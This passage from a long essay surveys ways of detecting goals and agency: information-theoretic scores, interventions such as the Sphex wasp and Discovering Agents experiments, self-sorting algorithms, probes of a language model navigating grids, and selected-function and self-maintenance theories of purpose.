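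An observer could treat the second mouse as part of the first one's surroundings and measure only the first. That gives a definite score as long as the second mouse keeps its habits. But if the second mouse changes its habits in response to the first, the score may no longer predict anything. The definition therefore answers the objections about the missing cheese, the stone and the black hole, but not the ones about fineness and interaction.

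Rajcic and Søgaard conclude, correctly, that such scores measure the fit between a system and the model an observer uses to describe it. But once the observer has chosen the cheese as the outcome and the two paths as the options, the mouse's behaviour determines the score, and a mouse that chooses at random will not score above 0.

### What the observer has to supply

The choice of outcomes to measure matters much more with an unfamiliar organism than with a mouse. If biologists studying the plankton that rise and sink during the day had measured only temperature and the amount of food, every goal they could state might have scored low, and adding light to the list might have given a much higher score. The neighbour who wants an even number of doors in the street would likewise score badly on any list of ordinary human aims, because the list would leave out that aim.

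MacDermott and colleagues point out that the score may also change if the observer describes an outcome with a variable that has many possible values instead of a yes or no. Their method requires the observer to try other policies in the system's environment and see what happens, which an astronomer with only a recorded signal cannot do.

A system may also fail at a goal because it is weak or mistaken. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a method by Everitt and colleagues that measures what a system can do, then compares its behaviour with the best use of those abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that, in language models, this measure is distinct from performance. It also cites a proof that inaccuracies in a system's picture of the world limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour. Both results make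 it risky to conclude that an organism has no goal because it performs badly.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that doesn't require naming a particular goal. It compares two ways of producing a policy. One picks a policy at random, and the other picks a utility function at random and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy counts as goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely than the first to produce it.

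They estimated this ratio by training classifiers on policies for 10,000 small random worlds. The best clue was whether a policy chose actions that left the system where it was. Policies the classifiers rated as more goal-directed did this less often and could reach more states. This makes sense for randomly chosen goals, since the best state is usually somewhere else. But this clue would count against the cat crouching at the mousehole, whose purpose requires it to stay still.

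Xu and Rivera also consider assigning random utilities to only a few states, which favours policies that plan further ahead. The observer no longer supplies a list of goals, but still has to decide how to sample them.

### Whether a universal language would help

An observer could try to avoid these choices by considering every goal and every mechanism that a computer program could describe. This set would include the right hypothesis as long as some program describes it. Orseau and colleagues discuss a version of this idea that gives each program a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight.

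But the length of a program still depends on the language it is written in. Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a long row of zeros. In an ordinary programming language, the shortest program that fits the row prints zeros forever. In a more unusual language, a program that will soon switch to ones could be shorter, and an observer using that language would expect a one next.

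*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of language matters only when there is little data. It also recommends putting existing knowledge before the new data, so that the whole sequence is long from the start. However, with an unfamiliar organism, the observer may have little relevant knowledge to add, and much of it may be about humans.

Neth also points out that no computer can carry out the full calculation that eventually brings observers who use different languages to agree. Computers can approximate it, but observers who use the approximations do not always come to agree, so their choice of language can have a lasting effect on their conclusions.

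Even the ideal calculation makes observers agree only about what the system will do next. They can still disagree about whether it is an agent if the agent and device descriptions make the same predictions. Suppose the agent description is 10 bits shorter than the device description in one language and 10 bits longer in another. Observers using the first language will favour the agent description by 1,024 to 1, those using the second will favour the device description by the same ratio, and no further behaviour will change either ratio. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the difference between two languages is a constant, but it can be arbitrarily large.

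Orseau and colleagues found a related problem. A universal language can express a program that takes any goal and computes how to pursue it. Adding this program to a description of an agent turns that description into one of a device. The device description is therefore at most a fixed amount longer than the agent description, however purposeful the system seems.

To prevent this, they suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But this penalty doesn't count the time the agent description spends planning, so it could make everything look like an agent. To compensate, they propose counting the goal's length twice. Each step is sensible, but the observer is again choosing how heavily to penalise a goal.

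In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how much can depend on the language when a system acts instead of only predicting. They study Legg and Hutter's score, which adds up how well a system does in every computable environment, giving simpler environments more weight. AIXI is an idealised agent designed to get the highest possible score. By changing the language, Leike and Hutter can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum and any computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

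The trick is to give most of the weight to an environment that gives no further reward once a system departs from the favoured policy.

Nobody would choose such a language in practice, but requiring a natural one doesn't settle which language to use. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring a short translation to or from some reference language, and concludes that this only moves the choice to the reference language. A language that humans find natural would probably be good enough for describing the goals of mice, but there is less reason to expect it to give short descriptions of the goals of something very unlike us.

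More data can still rule out hypotheses that make different predictions. In the fork example, many more trials of the same kind would rule out the devices that turn at random or prefer one side. The probability that the animal is an agent would then settle at two-thirds, which reflects only the priors of 1/4 for the agent that seeks food and 1/8 for the device that follows the smell of food. To distinguish between these two, the observer would have to put the smell and the food in different places.

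## Testing for purpose by changing the conditions

Putting the smell in one place and the food in another can show whether a system is following a fixed routine or pursuing a goal, which any number of ordinary trials would leave open. The two can produce the same behaviour as long as conditions stay the same. The behaviour differs only when a change stops the routine from leading to the goal. An experimenter can make that change alone, whereas an observer has to wait for it to happen, and other things may change at the same time.

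### The digger wasp

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and stores it underground as fresh food for her grubs. Before taking the cricket in, she leaves it at the entrance and goes down alone, apparently to check that all is well. In a well-known story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside. She comes out, drags it back to the entrance and goes down to check again. The experimenter moves the cricket forty times, and she repeats the check every time, never pulling the cricket straight in. Her behaviour, which had looked like a mother's care, now looks like a chain of movements in which each sets off the next. The writer Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, and Dennett used the story repeatedly over thirty years.

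In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the experiment in 1879. Fabre counted forty repetitions with one wasp, and her neighbours were just as persistent. But in a second colony some distance away, the wasps took their crickets straight into the burrow after a few trials. Fabre treated these wasps as the exception. In the early 1900s, the entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham described an American wasp that dropped the inspection after four to seven repetitions. The engineer who brought the story to cognitive scientists in 1963 left out both Fabre's second colony and the Peckhams' wasp.

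Later studies also had mixed results. One species repeated the visit up to twenty times before breaking the loop, and a related species no more than three or four times. Keijzer gives most weight to Jane Brockmann's work, published in 1985. She tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to fifteen different places between 2 and 8 centimetres from the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke the loop by pulling the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

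Even the repetition may be sensible. Brockmann thought that prey can easily jam in the burrow if the wasp pulls it in backwards, which would make it worth going in again. Some wasps also need to go inside to turn round. A person who kept finding their shopping moved might well check the house again each time.

A different change to the conditions makes a digger wasp look far more flexible. One species feeds grubs in multiple nests over several days and inspects each nest before bringing more caterpillars. The Dutch biologist Baerends and his wife built artificial nests so they could add or remove caterpillars between visits. The wasps adjusted how many they brought, and one inspection could affect what they did the next day, although the same species could also repeat the entrance routine twenty times.

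Keijzer suggests that the popular version of the wasp story is so gripping because the experimenter seems to control the wasp completely. In an experiment by Barrett and Johnson, moving shapes that usually looked alive stopped looking alive to people who could start the display themselves. If Keijzer is right, experimenters may stop seeing a purpose partly because they are causing the behaviour themselves.

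### If actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general rule for choosing what to change. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to make a profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse ends up on the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

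0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

The experimenter can change the ice, the location of the cheese, or both:

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

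A mouse that wants the cheese should go right in the first and last rows and left in the other two. A mouse with a fixed habit of going right would also go right in the first and last rows, so an experimenter who changed both things at once could not tell the two mice apart. The mouse also needs a way to learn about each change, such as many trials under the new conditions.

The method can also separate ends from means, which the score based on maximum entropy cannot do. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

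To apply the criterion to a thermostat, the experimenter first identifies its action, switching on the heater when the room is below 20°C, and the outcome, the temperature of the room. The experimenter then changes how the action affects the outcome, for example by replacing the heater with a cooling unit, and checks whether the thermostat's rule changes. The rule stays the same. The thermostat switches the cooling unit on because the room is cold, the room gets colder, and the unit stays on. By this criterion, the thermostat is not an agent. It can correct for a draught only because a draught does not change what its switch does.

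Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Its "action" is to fill the pipe, and the outcome is that less water gets through. If someone widens the pipe, water flows round the rock, but the rock does not change what it does. Kenton and colleagues argue that the method in *Agents and Devices* could mistake such a rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does, and what the rock does happens to be ideal.

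The rock and the thermostat differ once we consider their origins. If the engineers had known that the machine would cool the room, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* counts as an agent. A rock that rolled into the pipe by accident was not put there by any such process. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This is plausible, but it again raises the question of whose purpose it is, since it was the engineers who would have adapted and who wanted a warm room.

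They draw the same conclusion about machines trained by reward. The training process generally adapts to a change in what actions do, but the finished policy doesn't. A chess program whose code is now fixed responds to every surprising move by its opponent, but it would not adapt if somebody secretly changed what its own moves do. It seems odd to conclude from this that the program was never trying to win.

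The test's result can also depend on what the experimenter counts as the system's rule. An engineer could add a circuit that reverses the thermostat's switch whenever heating seems to make the room colder. The modified thermostat would pass the test, but we could also describe the old switch and the new circuit together as one fixed rule.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies a system's decisions and goals under certain assumptions. One is that every agent responds to each change in the best possible way, which a confused animal would not do. The procedure also treats a person and a robot that share a single goal as one agent, so it is poorly suited to testing whether a group has a purpose beyond those of its members.

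### Worms, newts and sorted numbers

The biologist Michael Levin and his collaborators use interventions to look for goals in stranger systems, including tissues and short computer programs. They call this field diverse intelligence. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal as a target position in a "problem space", which can be ordinary space, the set of possible body shapes, or the set of possible patterns of gene activity. A system is competent to the extent that it can reach the target from different starting points, which is a form of plasticity.

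When researchers scramble the features of a tadpole's face, the features move back to roughly their proper places as it becomes a frog. Flatworms exposed to barium, which blocks channels in their cells, lose their heads and then grow new ones that can function in barium. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) reports that this adaptation involves changes in only a handful of genes out of tens of thousands. In newts, a cross-section of a kidney tubule normally contains eight to ten cells. If experimenters enlarge the cells by giving them extra copies of the genome, fewer cells form a tubule of the same size, and when the cells are enormous, a single one bends round to enclose the central channel.

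The newt is the best of these examples because the outcome stays the same while the mechanism changes. But a constant outcome does not show that the cells store a target and compare their current shape with it. Hartl and colleagues say only that such processes "may involve" this. They argue that the flatworms could not have found the right genes by trial and error in the time available. This suggests some shortcut, but leaves open whether the shortcut involves a goal.

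Computer programs are useful here because nothing in them is hidden. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) adapts three standard methods for sorting a list of numbers. Normally, one central program moves all the numbers, but in this version each number is a "cell" that follows its own rule. In bubble sort, a cell swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. In selection sort, a cell tries to swap into a target position, which starts at the left end of the list and moves one place to the right whenever the cell already there has a smaller value.

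They then made some cells faulty. One kind of faulty cell never started a swap but could still be part of one, and the other kind never moved at all. They counted how many cells were out of order at the end, averaged over 100 runs:

| Faulty cells | Bubble sort, movable | Bubble sort, immovable | Selection sort, movable | Selection sort, immovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.91 | 2.24 | 1.0 |
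| 2 | 0.8 | 3.72 | 4.36 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 5.37 | 13.24 | 2.91 |

The arrays that sorted themselves ended with fewer errors than the centrally controlled versions. Zhang and colleagues also found that an array sometimes became less ordered before becoming more ordered, which they call delayed gratification. They contrast this with two magnets separated by a piece of wood, which press against it and never go around. They score delayed gratification as the gain after a setback minus the loss, divided by the loss, so losing 4 percentage points of order and then gaining 5 scores 0.25.

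Any process that has setbacks and still ends up well sorted tends to score above zero, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether the score rose with the number of faulty cells. For bubble sort, it rose from 0.24 with none to 0.37 with three, and for insertion sort, from 1.10 to 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend. They conclude that bubble sort and insertion sort backtrack in response to these obstacles and not at random. But faulty cells alter the path of any fixed procedure, and the centrally controlled versions of both methods showed the same trend.

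Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe the cells' rules as having no feedback, on the grounds that no step checks whether a move has helped. A cell does compare its value with another cell's before each swap, but nothing in the array registers how well sorted the whole array is.

The main objection is that the observers supplied the goal. Programmers wrote these methods to sort numbers, and the researchers chose to measure how sorted the numbers were. In a recorded conversation, *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, one speaker says that "once you view it as navigating that space" you can ask how competently the numbers navigate it. This view is a reasonable starting point for an investigation, but it doesn't show that the array has a goal.

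The results for bubble sort can be described at least as well without saying that the array aims for sorted order. An immovable cell divides the row in two, and no number can cross it. Each side sorts itself and then stops, usually with an error on either side of the immovable cell, which is why one such cell leaves about two errors. The array ends in a state where no cell can make another swap, even though it is not fully sorted. If we had to name a goal from the behaviour alone, that state would be a better choice than sorted order, but it sounds much less like a purpose. The array would also fail the test in *Discovering Agents*, because its cells would follow the same rules whatever effect their swaps had.

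Zhang and colleagues' most surprising result was clustering that nobody had programmed. When they mixed cells following different sorting methods in the same array, cells using the same method tended to gather during the sorting, though no cell could detect another's method. With bubble and selection sort mixed, the share of cells with a neighbour from their own group began at 0.5 and peaked at 0.72. In a control where both groups in fact followed the same method, the peak was 0.65.

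This answers part of the objection, since the programmers did not ask for clusters. But a simple difference in speed could explain the clusters, as Zhang and colleagues accept. Selection sort needs about 1,100 swaps to finish and bubble sort about 2,450, so the faster cells reach their places first and the slower ones catch up. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the array may "aim for" a particular degree of clustering. To test that, someone would have to scatter a cluster halfway through the sort and see whether it forms again.

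In another experiment, some cells sorted upwards and others downwards. These arrays settled at between 38 and 74 per cent sorted, depending on which combination of sorting methods the cells used. Nobody would call being 38 per cent sorted an array's goal, although the array reached that state as reliably as other arrays reach perfect order.

### Behaviour and internal states together

An experimenter can also look inside a system while changing its surroundings. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests of this kind to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) attempts something similar with OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a text map of a square grid and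 instructions to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to dense mazes.

The model chose a best available move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. The researchers then rotated the grids, reflected them, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which makes the task harder. The model did about as well as before, so it was not relying on a habit such as heading for the top right corner.

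Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. This change is close to the kind Kenton and colleagues recommend, and a system that fetched the key only to open the door should have ignored it. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

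To study the model's internal states, they trained small programs called probes to work out the contents of each square from the activity inside the model. The best probes were right for about 70 per cent of squares. They usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but were worse at finding walls. This gave the researchers a rough map of what the model seemed to "believe", and they could check whether its moves made sense on that map:

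| Density of walls | Moves correct on the real grid | Moves correct on the decoded map | Mistakes that were correct on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, about 58 per cent of the model's mistakes would have been good moves if the decoded map had been accurate. The researchers attribute many of the failures to a blurred picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. Decoding the map has an advantage over watching behaviour alone, which can't distinguish a traveller with a bad map from one with no destination. Some mistakes would match the map by chance, though, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal.

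In almost every condition, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, which is odd if the map guided them. The researchers attribute this to having reduced a blurred position to a single square. The fit with the map improved when they allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, while the accuracy of predicting the next move from the model's internal activity rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. Longer plans became harder to predict. Before reasoning, a probe could predict the next five moves exactly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent by chance. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the general layout towards the immediate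 step.

However, a probe can only detect information inside a model, not show whether the model uses it. To test this, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they did it in every layer of the network at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had worked had no effect. The experiments therefore did not show that the information the probes found about the goal steered the model.

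Finding the goal's position in the model doesn't show that the model is trying to reach it, since a system trying to avoid the square would also need to represent its position. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that distinguishing one goal from a more finely specified one is as difficult with internal evidence as it is with behaviour. The instructions settled the matter in these experiments because they told the model where to go, but we have no such instructions for an unfamiliar organism.

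### Choosing the obstacle, the timescale and the space

Every intervention reflects a guess about what the system's goal might be. The wasps seemed mindless when the experimenter moved a cricket and careful when he changed the number of caterpillars. An obstacle can also be too hard. When the researchers hid parts of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B, it walked into walls and headed for known dead ends, and they could no longer tell whether it lacked the goal or the ability to reach it. They left that version out of their main experiments.

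The length of a test also matters. Brockmann stopped after moving the prey fifteen times, so a wasp that needed twenty moves to escape would have counted as stuck. Pezzulo and Levin use the term "cognitive light cone" for the size, in space and time, of the largest goals a system can pursue. A bacterium tracks the sugar around it over a short time, while a person may work towards stable food prices in the next century. An experimenter who watches for an afternoon may see only drift in a system whose goals take decades to pursue.

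Kenton and colleagues admit that their results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. An experimenter who left the cheese out of the variables would conclude that the mouse wanted to be in a particular square for its own sake. Likewise, someone who tracked only where a flatworm crawled would miss its recovery from barium, which occurs through changes in gene activity. A system that shows no sign of adapting may therefore be adapting in a way nobody has measured.

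A system can also fail to adapt and still have a purpose. Someone who checks a locked door ten times every night is following a rigid routine, but they want the house to be safe. The twelve wasps that never skipped the inspection still found their prey in all fifteen places and dragged it back to the entrance every time.

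## Purposes that belong to the system itself

Someone who checks the front door every night wants the house to be safe, whether or not an observer finds it useful to say so. Many philosophers think every genuine purpose is like this and needs a source in the system that has it. Some look for that source in the system's past, and others in how the system keeps itself going now.

### Selected functions

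In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so only the pumping is a function. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) credits Wright's article with decisively changing the debate. Much later work refined Wright's idea, even where the writers denied doing so.

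The analysis counts some accidental effects as purposes. Christopher Boorse, another philosopher, imagined a scientist working near a gas hose that springs a leak. The gas knocks the scientist out before they can mend the hose, so the leak remains because it knocked them out. But nobody would say that the leak is *for* knocking out scientists. *"Why" Functions* (1987) suggests that an effect can explain a thing's presence if the thing was selected from a variety of options for having that effect, which the leak was not.

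In Ruth Millikan's theory of "proper functions", a thing's function depends partly on what it was copied from. A heart is for pumping because it descends from earlier hearts whose pumping helped their owners leave descendants. A diseased heart counts as failing because it doesn't pump as those earlier hearts did.

The usual test case for this view is Swampman. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 2014) quotes the story, which the philosopher Donald Davidson told about himself in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica moves into his house and seems to write articles on philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson denied that the replica had any thoughts, or that it could recognise his friends, since it had never met them.

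Davidson's reason concerned what Swampman had never learned. Millikan's theory also implies that Swampman's heart is not for pumping and its eyes are not for seeing, because it has no ancestors. This is hard to accept. If Swampman gets thirsty and walks to the fridge, it seems to be trying to get a drink just as much as Davidson would have been. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls philosophers who react this way "Swampman intuitionists".

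Defenders of the historical view have several replies. Millikan observes that many writers on functions assume they are analysing an ordinary concept. She aimed instead for a theory of what functions are, and a good theory may overturn some everyday judgements. Read and Allesøe (2019), in *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was*, argue that the thought experiment does not account for its own details, particularly that Swampman appears suddenly and in a different place from Davidson. These details may undermine the idea that Swampman would simply carry on with Davidson's life, but they don't affect whether its heart is for pumping.

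*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* tries to reconcile the two sides with a weaker historical condition, which requires a causal reason why a structure is *still* present. Swampman's heart seems to meet this condition within minutes, because if it had not pumped, the body would have died and the heart would have begun to decay.

In practice, a duplicate like Swampman is so improbable that an explorer who found an intricate pump inside an unfamiliar animal could be fairly sure it had a history of selection or design. But the explorer would need to know that history to identify the pump's function, and would have no way to see it.

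A history of selection also explains the purpose of a body part more easily than the purpose of a whole animal's behaviour. Talons may be for gripping prey, but that does not tell us whether a particular falcon is hunting or playing. *Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich, 2024) reports the further criticism that selection can work only if organisms are already keeping themselves alive and reproducing. If those organisms already have goals, goals cannot come from selection.

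### Systems that sustain themselves

Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?*, look for the source of purpose in present organisation instead. They argue that a living thing's activity helps determine the conditions of its own existence, and that maintaining those conditions is its goal. The goal belongs to the organism because the organism would not exist without pursuing it. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* notes that supporters of this approach often cite Kant's account of organisms as a forerunner.

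In this theory, a constraint is a structure that channels a process and is not changed by it over the relevant time. A pipe constrains the flow of water, and an enzyme constrains a chemical reaction. A cell makes its own enzymes, whereas a pipe has to be made by a plumber. The enzymes help build the cell's membrane, which keeps them together so that they can work. The theory calls this mutual dependence "closure of constraints". Every constraint in the network depends on another for its production or repair, and directly or indirectly helps to maintain that other one.

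A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl reliably reaches its final state, but being at the bottom does nothing to produce the marble or the bowl. Bich therefore calls the marble's behaviour directionality and does not count the final state as a goal.

Bich also uses a distinction between serving a purpose and having one, which the philosopher Hans Jonas drew in 1953 when criticising the cyberneticists. A thermostat serves the purposes of the people in the house. The mechanism that steadies a mammal's temperature also serves a purpose, but that purpose belongs to the animal, which produces and maintains the mechanism and depends on it to survive.

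This account does not require the system to resemble a person. In principle, an observer could block one process at a time and see which others decline, without imagining what the system wants or judging whether its movements look efficient. The observer could use the resulting network of dependence to identify a goal as well as detect one, since it shows which processes the system has to keep going.

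### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned this approach into a test. They describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to its own goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they draw three conditions that they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

**Individuality** requires the system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A gas has no identity of its own, because its container sets its limits. A desk, lamp and computer form a "workplace" only because somebody groups them for convenience. If every agent needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, that observer would also be an agent and would need another observer, and so on without end.

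**Interactional asymmetry** requires the system to be an active source of its interaction with the world. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider energy, as the cyberneticists had, but a gliding bird takes its energy from the wind and is still acting. They then consider statistical influence. But gravity dominates the fall of a diver as much as the fall of someone who has slipped off the same cliff, and only the diver is acting. Their solution is that an agent sometimes changes the *conditions* of its interaction:

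dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, because the agent and the environment influence each other. In the third, the agent's state alone changes some of the conditions, p, during a limited time, T. While the diver stands on the cliff, the body and the ground push on each other. A few muscle movements change the conditions, and gravity then causes nearly all of the diver's motion. Similarly, the bird tilts its wings and the wind carries it.

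**Normativity** requires a system to regulate its interactions according to its own norms, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet does not meet this condition, because it cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from a distinct individual's own muscles, but they are not actions, because the person does not regulate them according to any norm. Conversely, when a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth is good for the kitten by the kitten's own norms, but the mother is the one acting.

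Barandiaran and colleagues then define the kind of organisation that meets all three requirements. They describe a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down if isolated. The network also depends on conditions in its environment. It is an agent if it changes how it interacts with that environment in a way that helps maintain some of its own processes.

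They hope that a finished version could work "almost automatically". Given a mathematical model with unlabelled variables, it would identify the system's boundary and norms and determine whether the system was an agent. They admit that the present version falls short, partly because the modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a changed condition or as an ordinary variable. Abel and colleagues think agency depends on a frame because of choices like this.

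### Acts that can succeed or fail

Not everything an agent does is purposeful. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama set out what makes a particular piece of behaviour purposeful. They describe a goal as an attractor, a state towards which a system tends, but argue that a goal must be more than this. If a goal were just the state in which a system ends up, no system could fail to reach its goal, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die.

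They therefore look at the whole course of an action. A goal must begin shaping the behaviour when the action starts. Someone who finds a 50-euro note in the street bends down in order to pick it up, but was not walking there in order to find it. During the action, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method. This ability is close to persistence and plasticity.

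The newer part of the proposal concerns what the agent does after it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, it should stop and move on to something appropriate, such as the next step in a larger plan. If it fails, the failure should affect what it does next. It may adjust its aim, as a darts player does, try another method, or give up and turn to another goal that makes sense given its other aims.

Barandiaran and Rama illustrate this with a party guest who wants ginger ale in a particular kind of glass. The fridge and the pantry have none, so the guest goes to a shop, then to a café. Going to each place is a means of getting the drink, which is itself a means of feeling at home at the party. This suggests that we can work out how specifically to describe a goal by seeing which substitutes the system accepts. A guest who happily accepted iced tea instead probably just wanted a cold drink. Similarly,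 if the cat at the mousehole ignored a bird that landed beside it, that would be some evidence that it was waiting for a mouse.

Barandiaran and Rama's main case is a mistake that infants make between 8 and 12 months of age. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama explain this as a conflict between the habit of going to A and the goal of getting the toy. Infants look at the people around them more often just after a failed search, which suggests that the failure matters to them. A simple count of where the infants reach would make A look like the goal.

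The requirements are too strict in at least one case. Barandiaran and Rama classify compulsive checking of a locked door as blind repetition, like a faulty washing machine that keeps running the same programme. But wanting the house to be safe may explain why the person checks the door and not the bookcase, even if it cannot explain why they check it a tenth time.

Barandiaran and Rama also deny that a robot reaches a goal of its own when it finishes a task and halts, because finishing makes no difference to it. They rule out such a goal because the robot lacks a fragile network of activities that has to keep itself going. Behaviour alone does not establish that the robot has no goal of its own, since it could easily try a second route after the first one failed, then move on to another job when it succeeded.

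### A bacterium, a flame, a missile and a corporation

Only the bacterium's 2009 verdict comes from Barandiaran and colleagues' own list of examples. The other answers apply their conditions, and Barandiaran and Rama's requirements, to new cases:

| System | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Acts that can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes, it makes and repairs its own membrane | Yes, it changes how it swims | Yes, it needs food to keep going | Partly, as it corrects its course but has few other methods |
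| Candle flame | Arguably, as its heat and its fuel supply sustain each other | No | Weakly, as it can go out | No |
| Missile | No, its parts do not maintain each other | It steers | No, its target comes from its makers | No, a miss changes nothing for it |
| Corporation | Arguably, as sales pay for the staff who make the goods | Yes, it can change its prices or suppliers | Arguably, as it can go bankrupt | Yes, it can replace a failed product |

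A candle flame is a difficult case because it sustains itself. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and makes the air rise, which draws in fresh oxygen. But the flame fails the 2009 test because it does not regulate anything. When the wax runs low, the flame cannot burn more slowly to make the wax last.

Such cases are harder for Mossio and Bich's original account. Bich gives the example of the regular cells of moving liquid that form in a thin layer of water heated from below. On some interpretations, the pattern constrains the particles that make it up and so helps to maintain itself, which would give it a purpose. Bich thinks there are good reasons to deny this, including that the pattern depends entirely on outside conditions, but accepts that the original account left the question open. The account also left open whether an ecosystem has purposes.

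Bich's revision adds regulatory control. A cell breaks down glucose for energy only when its energy is low, and it makes only some of its proteins at any one time. Some of its parts sense conditions and switch other parts on or off. A kinase, for example, is an enzyme that can activate or inhibit other enzymes when a signal is present. Bich concludes that organisms not only have goals but actively pursue them, so the account can cover the different things an organism does to stay alive. By this standard, a hurricane that steadies itself would not have a purpose unless it also had parts that regulated others in this way.

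Barandiaran and colleagues say that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it satisfies only norms imposed from outside. The missile is the clearest example of such a system. When it hits a decoy flare, it has therefore neither succeeded nor failed by any standard of its own, and there is no fact about whether its goal was to hit the flare or the aircraft.

A corporation is a surprisingly good candidate for a system with its own purposes. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that this approach can establish autonomous agency in systems that contain humans as parts, whereas the usual philosophical approach based on intentions cannot. The 2009 conditions do not require an agent to be alive, and a company can outlast everyone who founded it. However, a company's boundary is less clear than a cell's, since a contractor may work for several companies. A company would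 also be partly a tool if its owners set its aims. Barandiaran and Rama's requirements concern habits supported by nerves and muscles, so they apply to a company only loosely.

### Whether every purpose serves survival

The goal of surviving could plausibly explain all the purposes of a bacterium, but not all the purposes of a person who paints, or of the neighbour who spends a salary on keeping the number of doors in the street even.

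Barandiaran and colleagues reply that metabolism is only one kind of organisation that can maintain itself, and that habits and social practices can too. Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper. They think that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but that a web of habits can form an identity with its own needs. The neighbour's project could then be good for the neighbour's way of living even if it harms their health and finances.

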